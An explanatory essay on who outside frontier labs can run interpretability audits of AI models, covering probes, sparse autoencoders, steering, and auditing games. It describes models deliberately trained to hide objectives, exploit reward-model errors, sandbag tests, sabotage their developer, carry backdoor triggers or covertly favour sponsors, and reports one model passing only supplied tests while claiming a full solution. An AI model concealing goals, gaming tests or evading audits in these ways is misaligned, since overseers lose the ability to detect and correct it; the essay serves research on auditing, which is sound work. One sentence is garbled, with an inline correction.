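# Who can audit AI models from the inside? The supply of skilled interpretability practitioners outside frontier labs

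## What an interpretability audit is and who might carry one out

In an interpretability audit, investigators look for unwanted aims or behaviours in an AI model by examining its internal workings as well as its answers. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter a neural network's internals to learn how it computes its outputs. Many people with this training work for frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. An audit independent of those companies has to rely on outside practitioners, people skilled in interpretability who don't work for any frontier lab.

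The word "audit" often covers more than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for third-party checks on a developer's safety and security claims as a whole, including its governance and protection against theft. An interpretability audit would be one part of such an audit, or a smaller, separate job.

### Weights, activations and answers

A language model is a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model as a long list of matrices, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a particular task) as a change to the numbers in them. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

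To process a prompt, the model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer reads the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in before passing the list to the next layer. The intermediate values are called activations. In ordinary use, the activations change with each prompt while the weights stay the same.

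*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in any weight or activation would change the output) and the freedom to fine-tune. Training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results fall into a separate category, outside-the-box access. An auditor can therefore have all of a model's weights without seeing any of its training data.

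Testing answers shows directly what the system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on this ground that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. But nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician. Tests of answers alone failed to find this loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician the models favoured.

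Examining a model's internals can help auditors detect bias. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, simulated the use of language models in court judgments, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They changed how the model internally represented a protected attribute, such as gender, without changing the text of each case. The decisions often shifted substantially, even where standard tests on the input text had suggested little or no bias.

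Internal methods do not always outperform methods that use only a model's answers. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of test models with planted behaviours, the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. *Pando* (2026) reports that access to internals helped only when the method isolated the features that drove the model's decision, which most of the white-box methods tested failed to do. Auditors should probably start with the model's answers and use the internals to investigate whatever those answers leave unresolved.

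### Four techniques

A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores a model's activations for whether some piece of information is present. The auditor collects prompts with and without the property of interest, records the activations h for each, and fits coefficients w so that the product w·h is high for one set and low for the other. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' podcast that such probes could detect harmful requests even where a cleverly worded prompt had got the model to comply.

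A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many separate features, some of which people can name. This helps because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder approximates the activations as a sum, h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, over a much larger set of features f, with nearly all the amounts a equal to zero. It learns these features without labelled examples (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026), so it may reveal something the auditor had not thought to look for.

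Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which part of the network carries a given piece of information. In Nanda's example, a researcher asks the model what sport Babe Ruth plays, but replaces the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

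Steering adds a chosen direction v to the model's activations h while it runs, giving h′ = h + λv, where λ sets the strength. The auditor watches how the output changes. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct tests of whether a feature causes a behaviour or is only correlated with it.

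In an audit, a probe that detects "sponsored product" in the activations shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, an auditor can use patching or steering to change the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes, which is closer to an ordinary controlled experiment.

How an auditor combines the tools depends on what they already suspect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad approaches. In reverse engineering, the researcher splits the network into parts, proposes a role for each part, and tests the proposal. In concept-based work, the researcher starts with a human concept and looks for whatever corresponds to it in the network. Concept-based work suits an auditor with a specific suspicion, who can name the concept in advance. Searching for aims that nobody has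 guessed needs more reverse engineering and is likely to be harder to staff.

### What the weights do not supply

Access to the weights makes all four techniques possible, but an auditor still has to know how to use them. Nanda says a neural network is not really a black box, because every number in it is visible, but researchers don't know what the numbers mean.

Khilar's experiment illustrates the gap. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to misbehave when they saw a secret trigger phrase, then tried to recover the phrase from the weights alone. The obvious method, ranking every token (a word or word-piece) in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning change acts on it, was nearly useless by itself. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78, so the scores mostly reflected the starting model. The method worked once Khilar compared each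 token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" then ranked first out of 49,152.

Someone without the relevant experience could have run the naive version and reported the top entry in its ranked list as a finding. Even the successful version needs careful interpretation, because the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values. The method had found a reliable sign of the trigger, but the mechanism behind the trigger evidently lay at least partly outside those weights.

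Experts make similar mistakes. Nanda described to 80,000 Hours a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome as well. The edit seemed to have replaced the original fact. Later work suggested that it had overridden the fact without erasing it. If a prompt mentioned the tower in passing and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. Nanda also said that follow-up research had found errors in one of his own papers, whose evidence had seemed very good. The scarce input for an audit is therefore often the judgement to see what else could have produced a result.

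### A consumer group and a shopping assistant

A consumer group might want to know whether the makers of an open-weight shopping assistant trained it to favour a sponsor's products. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) lists a similar behaviour, "brand bias", in which a model promotes products affiliated with its developer as if the advice were neutral.

One experiment gives some reason to take the worry seriously. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a conventional search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one. With a chat assistant told to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of its users reported noticing any bias.

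In that experiment, the favouritism came from instructions given to the model, not from training. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the favouritism towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though harmful sponsored products remained a problem. A short request may not undo a preference trained into the weights. Training one in looks feasible for a small team, since *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on pairs of answers scored by how easily a reader could detect the advert.

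The consumer group has the weights and has rented a GPU, the type of processor that runs such models. In the terms used by Casper and colleagues, it has both black-box and white-box access. It lacks the training data, so it cannot search for paid-for examples, and it has nobody with interpretability expertise. If the group runs the assistant on its own GPU without the vendor's instructions, it examines only what the model learned in training. Finding nothing wrong would not clear the live service, where a line of hidden instructions could have the same effect as paid-for training examples.

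To test whether a model favors a sponsor's products, an auditor could first ask it for recommendations across many kinds of product and count how often it recommends the sponsor's. A high count would suggest favoritism, but the sponsor's products might be good or might appear often in ordinary web text. To help narrow down the explanation, the auditor might patch activations between two prompts that differ only in the brand name, or steer along a direction for "sponsor's brand", and see whether the recommendation changes accordingly.

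If the makers built the assistant on a public base model, the group can download that too and compare the two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this by running both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracting one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens, averaging the differences, and translating them into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The method doesn't require access to the fine-tuning data, which the consumer group lacks.

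I would not, however, be the right description of this to call it a ready-made answer.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

The method may reveal less in this case. The traces were strong because every fine-tuning example shared a subject, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces. A shopping assistant's training probably covered many ordinary purchases, with sponsored ones as a minority. The comparison might show only that the model was trained to talk about shopping, and the group would need someone who could distinguish this from evidence of favouritism.

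### Who could employ the auditors

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors who are expert and free of commercial or political influence. The organizations outside frontier labs that might employ such people vary widely in how well they meet those two conditions.

Non-profit research groups also work on interpretability for the public benefit. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* describes Transluce as a non-profit lab that builds tools for testing models and interpreting their inner workings, for use by evaluators, companies, governments and civil society. Developers have used its systems on frontier models, including Claude 4, so non-profits may still have ties to the labs.

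Interpretability companies do similar research as a business. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The company is unlikely to lack expertise, but a client would want to know who else pays it. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of such financial relationships mandatory.

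University groups develop methods and usually publish them. For example, Cyberey, Ji and Evans at the University of Virginia have released the code for their bias audits, which other auditors can reuse. Academics may be less interested in a routine check of one shopping assistant than in a new technique.

Government institutes can combine technical staff with official standing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Our Research Agenda* that it exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advert for AISI's Model Transparency team, lists sparse autoencoders and probes among the methods for detecting problems that behavioural tests miss. A biased shopping assistant would probably be a low priority for the institute.

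A complaint like the one about the shopping assistant would start with a campaign or consumer organisation. The nearest example is the AI Now Institute, a policy institute whose page *Our Research Areas* features data minimisation and algorithmic accountability in the public sector. Such organisations seem more likely to commission an audit than to run one. They could also work with a university. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, for example, evaluates AI systems with civil society and rights groups, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity*, although its work is not specifically on interpretability.

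Unpaid volunteers can do some of this work with free tools. A reader who commented on Transluce's founding letter asked a Llama model how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and the model answered zero. Using Transluce's public interface, the reader found that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The result is encouraging, but one corrected answer does not establish that those neurons caused the error. An auditor would have to repeat the test on other words and suppress unrelated neurons for comparison.

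## What a competent auditor must be able to do

A full interpretability audit has six steps. The auditor forms hypotheses about what the model might be doing, chooses methods that could distinguish between them, runs those methods, rules out false leads, confirms the surviving explanation by intervening in the model, and reports how much confidence that explanation deserves.

Researchers use auditing games to study how well people can find hidden behaviours in a model. A red team plants a behaviour, and a blue team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the red team knows the answer, it can score the result, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

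### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgement. A reward model can make systematic errors, which the chatbot can learn to exploit. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game based on this weakness.

The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make. In one, reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even in an omelette. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on AI-written documents that presented all 52 errors as real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and, at the same time, never to admit why it was doing so.

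The finished model also exploited the other five, and further errors that the researchers introduced only during testing. These behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned to associate them with high scores. The red team could therefore be fairly confident that it had given the model a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

Four blue teams investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts through an API. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list all 52 behaviours.

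The teams chatted with the model and listed its many oddities. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a supposedly private scratchpad for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes mentioned avoiding the subject of reward models.

The three teams with the weights and data all won in much the same way. Each found the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it had learned about errors in reward models. The best-performing team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features for one that responded to text about reward-model errors. This took 90 minutes. The fourth team never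 found the objective, despite a long effort.

### What the game shows about outsiders

The fourth team's position was the closest to that of most outside practitioners examining a frontier lab's model. Anthropic attributes the team's failure to the missing training data, but the team also lacked the weights, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. No team had the weights without the training data, which is the access the consumer group has to its open-weight shopping assistant.

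There is even less evidence on whether outsiders have the skill. Anthropic's announcement describes the auditors only as researchers who did not know the model's objective or training. One reader commented that they had filled in a form for external researchers but didn't get a place on "Team 4", which suggests that Anthropic drew the fourth team at least partly from outside. If so, the outsiders failed with the least access, and their result doesn't show how they would have done with the weights and the data.

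It is also unclear how much interpretability contributed. Anthropic's researchers were astonished by the success of the sparse autoencoder, but then noticed that the winning prompt and the incriminating documents were both about AI systems with unintended behaviours. Semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, found the documents equally well when given the same prompt. An auditor with access to the training data could therefore have won without examining the model's internals.

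Interpretability helped more when the researchers started from a symptom. When they searched the training data for text resembling the chocolate omelette recipe, they found other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included both the expected ones for cooking and some for reward-model errors. Switching those on and off established that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the work does not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

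The planted documents probably made the model easier to audit by any method. When the researchers had it write from an empty prompt, it mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. One researcher explained in the comments that this was an artefact of the training method, and that the rate would have been close to zero if the red team had mixed the documents into the model's original training data. *AuditBench* likewise found models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of a behaviour.

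### From a hypothesis to a verdict

In a real audit, no red team gives hints, so auditors need to think of the right possibilities themselves. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much hints matter. A red team prepared pairs of models that performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, but one model in each pair had an undesirable behaviour. A blue team had to identify that model and, if possible, work out what was wrong with it. Two of the six rounds used image classifiers and four used small language models.

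In the first round, the compromised classifier labelled images as trucks if they had a small red triangle in the corner. The blue team's best method measured how easily tiny, calculated changes to an image could push each classifier towards a chosen wrong label. It picked the compromised twin in 82% of 50 pairs. A hint about the colours in the poisoned data made no difference, but a hint that trucks were over-represented raised the figure to 100%, because the team could then concentrate on trucks. The truck hint did not help a cruder method, adding random noise to the images, which scored 58% without it and 54% with it. A good hint therefore seems to help only if the auditor's method already picks up some signal. The team could not reconstruct the triangle, even when it identified the compromised classifier in every pair.

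The language models gave more varied results. The team extracted one model's secret instructions in full, without a hint, using a prompt that opened a fake scratchpad. After a hint, it noticed that another model's stories about cancer patients tended to end happily, but it never worked out that the model was inventing cures for incurable diseases. It needed a very strong hint to discover that a third model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter.

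The fifth round resembles the case of the shopping assistant. The red team trained a one-billion-parameter model to promote Tide, a detergent brand, in answers about washing clothes. On standard benchmarks, the model only seemed weaker on geography. With hints about the right context, the blue team saw it invent companies with Tide-themed names and found that emoji could trigger promotions. Without such hints, an auditor has to work out which contexts to test, for instance by asking who would profit if the assistant's advice changed. An auditor who is poor at forming hypotheses will tend to stop at the benchmarks and report nothing unusual.

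To choose methods well, an auditor has to know what each one can detect. In the Tide round, the blue team also removed parts of the network, traced outputs back to input words, trained probes, and compared the twins with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models at once. None of this produced anything usable, but talking to the model about laundry did. A report that lists many tools without justifying any of them is a sign of weakness at this step. A competent auditor can say in advance which result would count against the hypothesis, and tries low-effort methods such as semantic search first.

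An auditor may have to repair a method to use it. The blue team's first crosscoder for the image classifiers found almost no relation between the twins' features, presumably because two networks trained separately from scratch represent things in unrelated directions. The team changed the crosscoder's training so that the twins had to share some features. The remaining features then acted as little more than on/off switches for one model or the other, so the team added a penalty to discourage them. The revised method picked the compromised twin in 9 of 15 pairs, but coin flips would do at least that well about 30% of the time. A person who can run published code but not diagnose its problems might have stopped at the first version, or reported 60% accuracy as a success.

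Even a team of specialists can struggle to rule out false leads. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by researchers at AISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on tests, and three harmless ones, and gave some of them distracting habits. A blue team of three or four people had to tell them apart. In the first phase, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and at 25% for one of the sandbaggers, the only model it said should be deployed.

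One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look larger. The blue team had the original Llama model as a trusted reference but still put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, perhaps because Yew performed worse than expected for its apparent size. The rules forbade the team from working out which model Yew came from, but a real auditor would be free to check for layers that leave their input unchanged.

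Another harmless model, Baobab, overused double negatives, which set off the team's linear probes for deception. The probes also correctly flagged the sandbagger that the team cleared, but the team did not trust them because it had no good way to tell a true alarm from a false one. An auditor who uses a probe should first check how it responds to odd but harmless models.

An auditor can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In the medical round of the Evil Twin game, the red team fine-tuned only the harmful model with LoRA, a method that attaches small extra modules to a network, so the blue team could tell the twins apart by the modules alone. In a real audit, the modules would show only that someone had fine-tuned the model, not why. If a report offers no innocent explanation for its main finding, the auditor probably did not look for one.

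Confirming a finding requires an intervention and a control. In the second phase of the AISI game, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability of the sandbagger the team had missed. But the same kind of training also improved some harmless models, so an auditor without a harmless model for comparison could easily mistake ordinary learning for recovered ability. The team ended the phase with two correct verdicts out of five. It caught one sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but dropped its correct accusation against the other sandbagger.

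Finally, an auditor has to report confidence honestly. The AISI game's rules required at least 90% confidence in every sandbagger and at most 50% for every harmless model, and Taylor and colleagues think it likely that the blue team exaggerated. A client paying for a definite answer could create a similar temptation. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, the auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor put it below 50% for two harmless models and noted the warning signs that a real audit would follow up. Such a report is much more useful to a client than one that gives near-certainty throughout or doesn't mention what the team had no time to test.

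### Person-hours per audit

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give team sizes or time limits, so any figure for the person-hours behind a successful audit in its game is an estimate. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat about teams spending "a few days" on such audits. If each team had three or four people, like AISI's blue team, and worked for three eight-hour days, it would have spent 72 to 96 person-hours. Three of the four teams succeeded, so each success would have taken 96 to 128 person-hours, counting the losing team's time. The 90-minute figure covers only the search for the key documents.

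| Game | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 72–96 person-hours per team (estimate) | Three of four teams found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues | 240 person-hours for five models, over two phases | Two of five verdicts correct |
| Treutlein and colleagues | At most 2 person-hours for five models | Five of five verdicts correct |

Much of the variation probably comes from the models and the access, and little from the auditors. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and an automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts per audit for the human to draw on. The AISI blue team did worse than chance against a red team that was trying to mislead it, despite having 48 person-hours per model and unlimited time to prepare its methods beforehand. If a model's makers may have hidden something and will not share the training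 data, one person-week per model seems too little.

### The open replication as an examination

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of Anthropic's test model that anyone can download, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on the original documents about the 52 errors, then on pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair that exploited more of the errors. Finally, they used AI-generated interrogations to train it to hide its objective.

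The copy exploits errors that the researchers held back from the second stage, and its objective is harder to uncover than the original's. Anthropic's auditors could sometimes get the original to reveal its objective by having it write the user's next message (1.2% of samples) or continue a third-person description of the assistant (11.4%). Both techniques almost always fail on the copy.

A sparse autoencoder was more promising. Anthropic had used one trained partly on the planted documents, an advantage an outsider would not normally have. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard one that Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama. They looked at the 20 features most active on the token introducing the assistant's reply. One of these also fired wherever the model exploited an error, for example by quoting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film.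 In ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to text about chemistry and other technical subjects, sometimes including machine learning. A candidate who relied on that usual meaning would probably pass over the feature.

This makes the model good practice material. The answer is known, ordinary questioning fails, and a trainer can adjust the difficulty by providing or withholding the training data. The model is less useful as an exam because the release names both the objective and the feature that reveals it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a person can't play an auditing game again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with human auditors, so there is no pass rate to judge a candidate against. They are also unsure whether finding the feature would have led a team to the objective.

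The examination also lacks a comparison model with no hidden objective, so a candidate who always reports one has an unfair advantage. In a commentary also titled *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and Bloom distinguish finding the right hypothesis, as in Anthropic's game, from weighing the evidence for a hypothesis set in advance, as in theirs. A candidate could be good at one and poor at the other, so an examiner should probably test both.

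An examiner could fix several of these problems by inventing new errors, repeating the published training procedure, and mixing in harmless models. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, told VentureBeat that making the original was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project". The published data and simpler training method should shorten the work. The test would still use planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on these can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

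Marks has suggested judging auditors by their record. A developer would give a new model to people known to be exceptionally good at finding hidden goals, and would take some assurance if they found none. How much assurance depends on how strong the evidence of their skill is. If a candidate offers a certificate instead, the client should ask whether earning it required passing a blind, scored test, and whether that test included harmless models.

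### Three grades of auditor

The grades below are this reference's own. They describe tasks an employer could watch someone perform, not degrees, job titles or publications.

An audit assistant can run standard interpretability tools under direction. Given an open-weight model and a written plan, the assistant can record activations, train a linear probe and test it on fresh examples, patch activations between two prompts, steer the model, and search the features of an existing sparse autoencoder. In the shopping case, the assistant would run the counts and comparisons a supervisor specified. The assistant keeps records that let someone else repeat the work and reports any result that looks wrong, but need not be able to explain it.

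A competent auditor can investigate an unfamiliar model, choose the methods and say how far the result can be trusted. A suitable test would give the candidate a set of unfamiliar models, some of them harmless, with no hints and a fixed time limit. The candidate should propose several hypotheses, give a reason for each method, test at least one innocent explanation for every finding, and include a control in every intervention. The examiner would then compare the candidate's stated confidence with the correct answers. Someone who catches every planted behaviour but also flags most of the harmless models is not competent, and neither is someone who would treat 9 correct answers out of 15 as strong evidence.

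A senior auditor can do all of this and also design and lead an audit, train others, and adapt methods when the standard ones fail. Before work starts, they can tell a client which conclusions the audit cannot reach without the training data. During the audit, they can work out why a tool such as the crosscoder is producing meaningless features and change how it works. They can also plant a behaviour in a similar model and ask colleagues to find it without telling them what it is. If the colleagues fail, the senior auditor knows to offer the client little reassurance when the same methods find nothing in the client's model.

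## How much of the work AI agents can do

Some of the work in those three grades no longer needs a person. An investigator agent is an AI system that carries out audit steps with tools it is given. Agents can now do most of what an audit assistant does, and much faster. They are weaker at ruling out false leads and at judging how far to trust a result. An outside body therefore probably needs fewer assistants, but it still needs a competent auditor for every audit.

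### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, released in February 2026, trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to hide one of 14 behaviours each. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, half of them with a stricter method that also showed the model examples of confessions to avoid.

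The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in all but one configuration it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 audits, which is more than any human team could do.

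| Extra tool | How it works | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | The target continues a reply that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three, unscaffolded | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
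| Petri summaries | The agent reads about tests run by another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares normal replies with replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In a scaffolded tool, a second model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results to the agent. Without this scaffolding, the same techniques added nothing, largely because the agent seldom used them. In two-thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

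The agent's success depended about as much on how the researchers had trained the target model as on which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat.

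Interpretability tools helped the agent mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by three to four points on models that had the stricter training. These results are less encouraging than Anthropic's July 2025 report that such tools, along with a search of the training data, were key to its agents winning the auditing game described above. The model in that game had also learned from planted documents, which may partly explain the difference.

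Some tools found the right evidence without helping the agent. One target model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that passed only the supplied tests and presented it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another target model was sceptical of AI regulation. There, features about AI governance led the agent to ask about specific laws, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1. A person reading the same list of features might have seen both clues.

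These success rates probably understate what agents can do now, since much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are available. But they overstate the agent's usefulness to a client, because an auditor can't hand over ten accusations of which one may be true. Someone has to choose between them. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

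### One person working with an agent

Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models in their game. One person working with an agent correctly judged all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The agent was Anthropic's internal version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer environment, while another scores how the target behaves. The agent generated test transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions.

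On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one the researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. It had also recorded clear evidence against the other two. In its notes on individual transcripts, it almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote its overall summary, because all five models also misbehaved in many unrelated ways. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had scored as bizarre.

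The agent would have succeeded without human help if the harmless models had behaved as well as the publicly released version of Claude. A person is therefore most valuable when a model is generally erratic, as a small developer's fine-tuned product may well be.

Auditing five models in two hours is close to the best case. One of the saboteurs, which had no training in concealment, wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor, Samuel Bowman, does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result doesn't show what a newly trained person could do with the same transcripts. The audit also didn't use interpretability, because Petri tests only behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say their agents have not been effective at comparing a model's average performance across many tasks, which an auditor might need to do to catch a model that deliberately underperforms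 by a small amount.

### Agents compared with experts

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on an interpretability task. Each agent had to search 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features in a small Google model for the one that best represented a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The researchers compared the agents' choices on 20 concepts with reference features that experts had curated.

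The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at finding features that respond to the concept and to little else, close to the experts' 98.9. But when the researchers steered the model along the chosen features to see whether its output changed as expected, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. To confirm a finding, an auditor needs features that change the model's behaviour, and agents were much weaker at identifying these.

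The agents often designed good experiments but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a supposed "cat" feature after noticing that it also responded to "Copycat" and "Catalytic". But when it searched for a Portuguese feature, it submitted one that responded more strongly to its own English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). A competent auditor who checks the measurements as well as the agent's conclusion should easily catch that error.

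Comparing agents with published human work is difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to work out what individual parts of a network did in six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls for each part and seemed competitive with the experts. But the underlying model had memorised the published answer to at least one task, and a simpler system that couldn't run its own experiments did about as well. Memorised answers and well-informed guesses would not help much with an unfamiliar model.

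The agent was sometimes right where the experts were wrong. In one published analysis, experts had labelled a component as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the component attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 25 AI-assisted people at detecting sabotage in records of research projects. The best models scored higher, but the margin was within the statistical uncertainty and the task did not involve a model's internals. The result is still a reason not to assume that a human auditor is more accurate than an AI agent. The case for keeping a human auditor is that agents and people make different mistakes, and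 that somebody has to be accountable for the verdict.

### More tests, and more results to judge

AI agents let less skilled people run more audit tests, but they also produce more findings, which increases the need for skilled people to judge whether each one is real.

The best evidence for the first effect comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 people tried to make an AI shopping assistant misbehave, with and without help from AI agents that suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With help, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches. Participants tested the shopping assistant only by conversing with it. For internal methods, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which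 takes directions in plain language and can propose a meaning for a feature, test it and revise it. Its designers intend it for both experts and non-experts. It should at least spare a human assistant much of the programming.

Park and colleagues' study also provides evidence for the second effect. Participants found more failures, but they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, and so used less of their own judgement about what counted as a failure.

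An unsupervised agent can follow a false lead for a long time. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used an agent to audit 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. One model favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. Without internal tools, the agent partly identified this bias, averaging 3.11 on a five-point scale. The researchers then gave the agent honesty steering as a tool, and the steered model mentioned lithium in a case where the patient was taking a different drug. The agent decided that the model was biased towards prescribing lithium, spent one whole audit on the idea and never tested age. With steering, its score fell to 1.00, the minimum.

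In the same study, all three internal tools helped the agent find racial bias. But the agent did not seem to know when a tool was likely to help, so someone else has to make that judgment. It also tended to stop early, using an average of only 3.4 of the 15 available turns with conversation alone.

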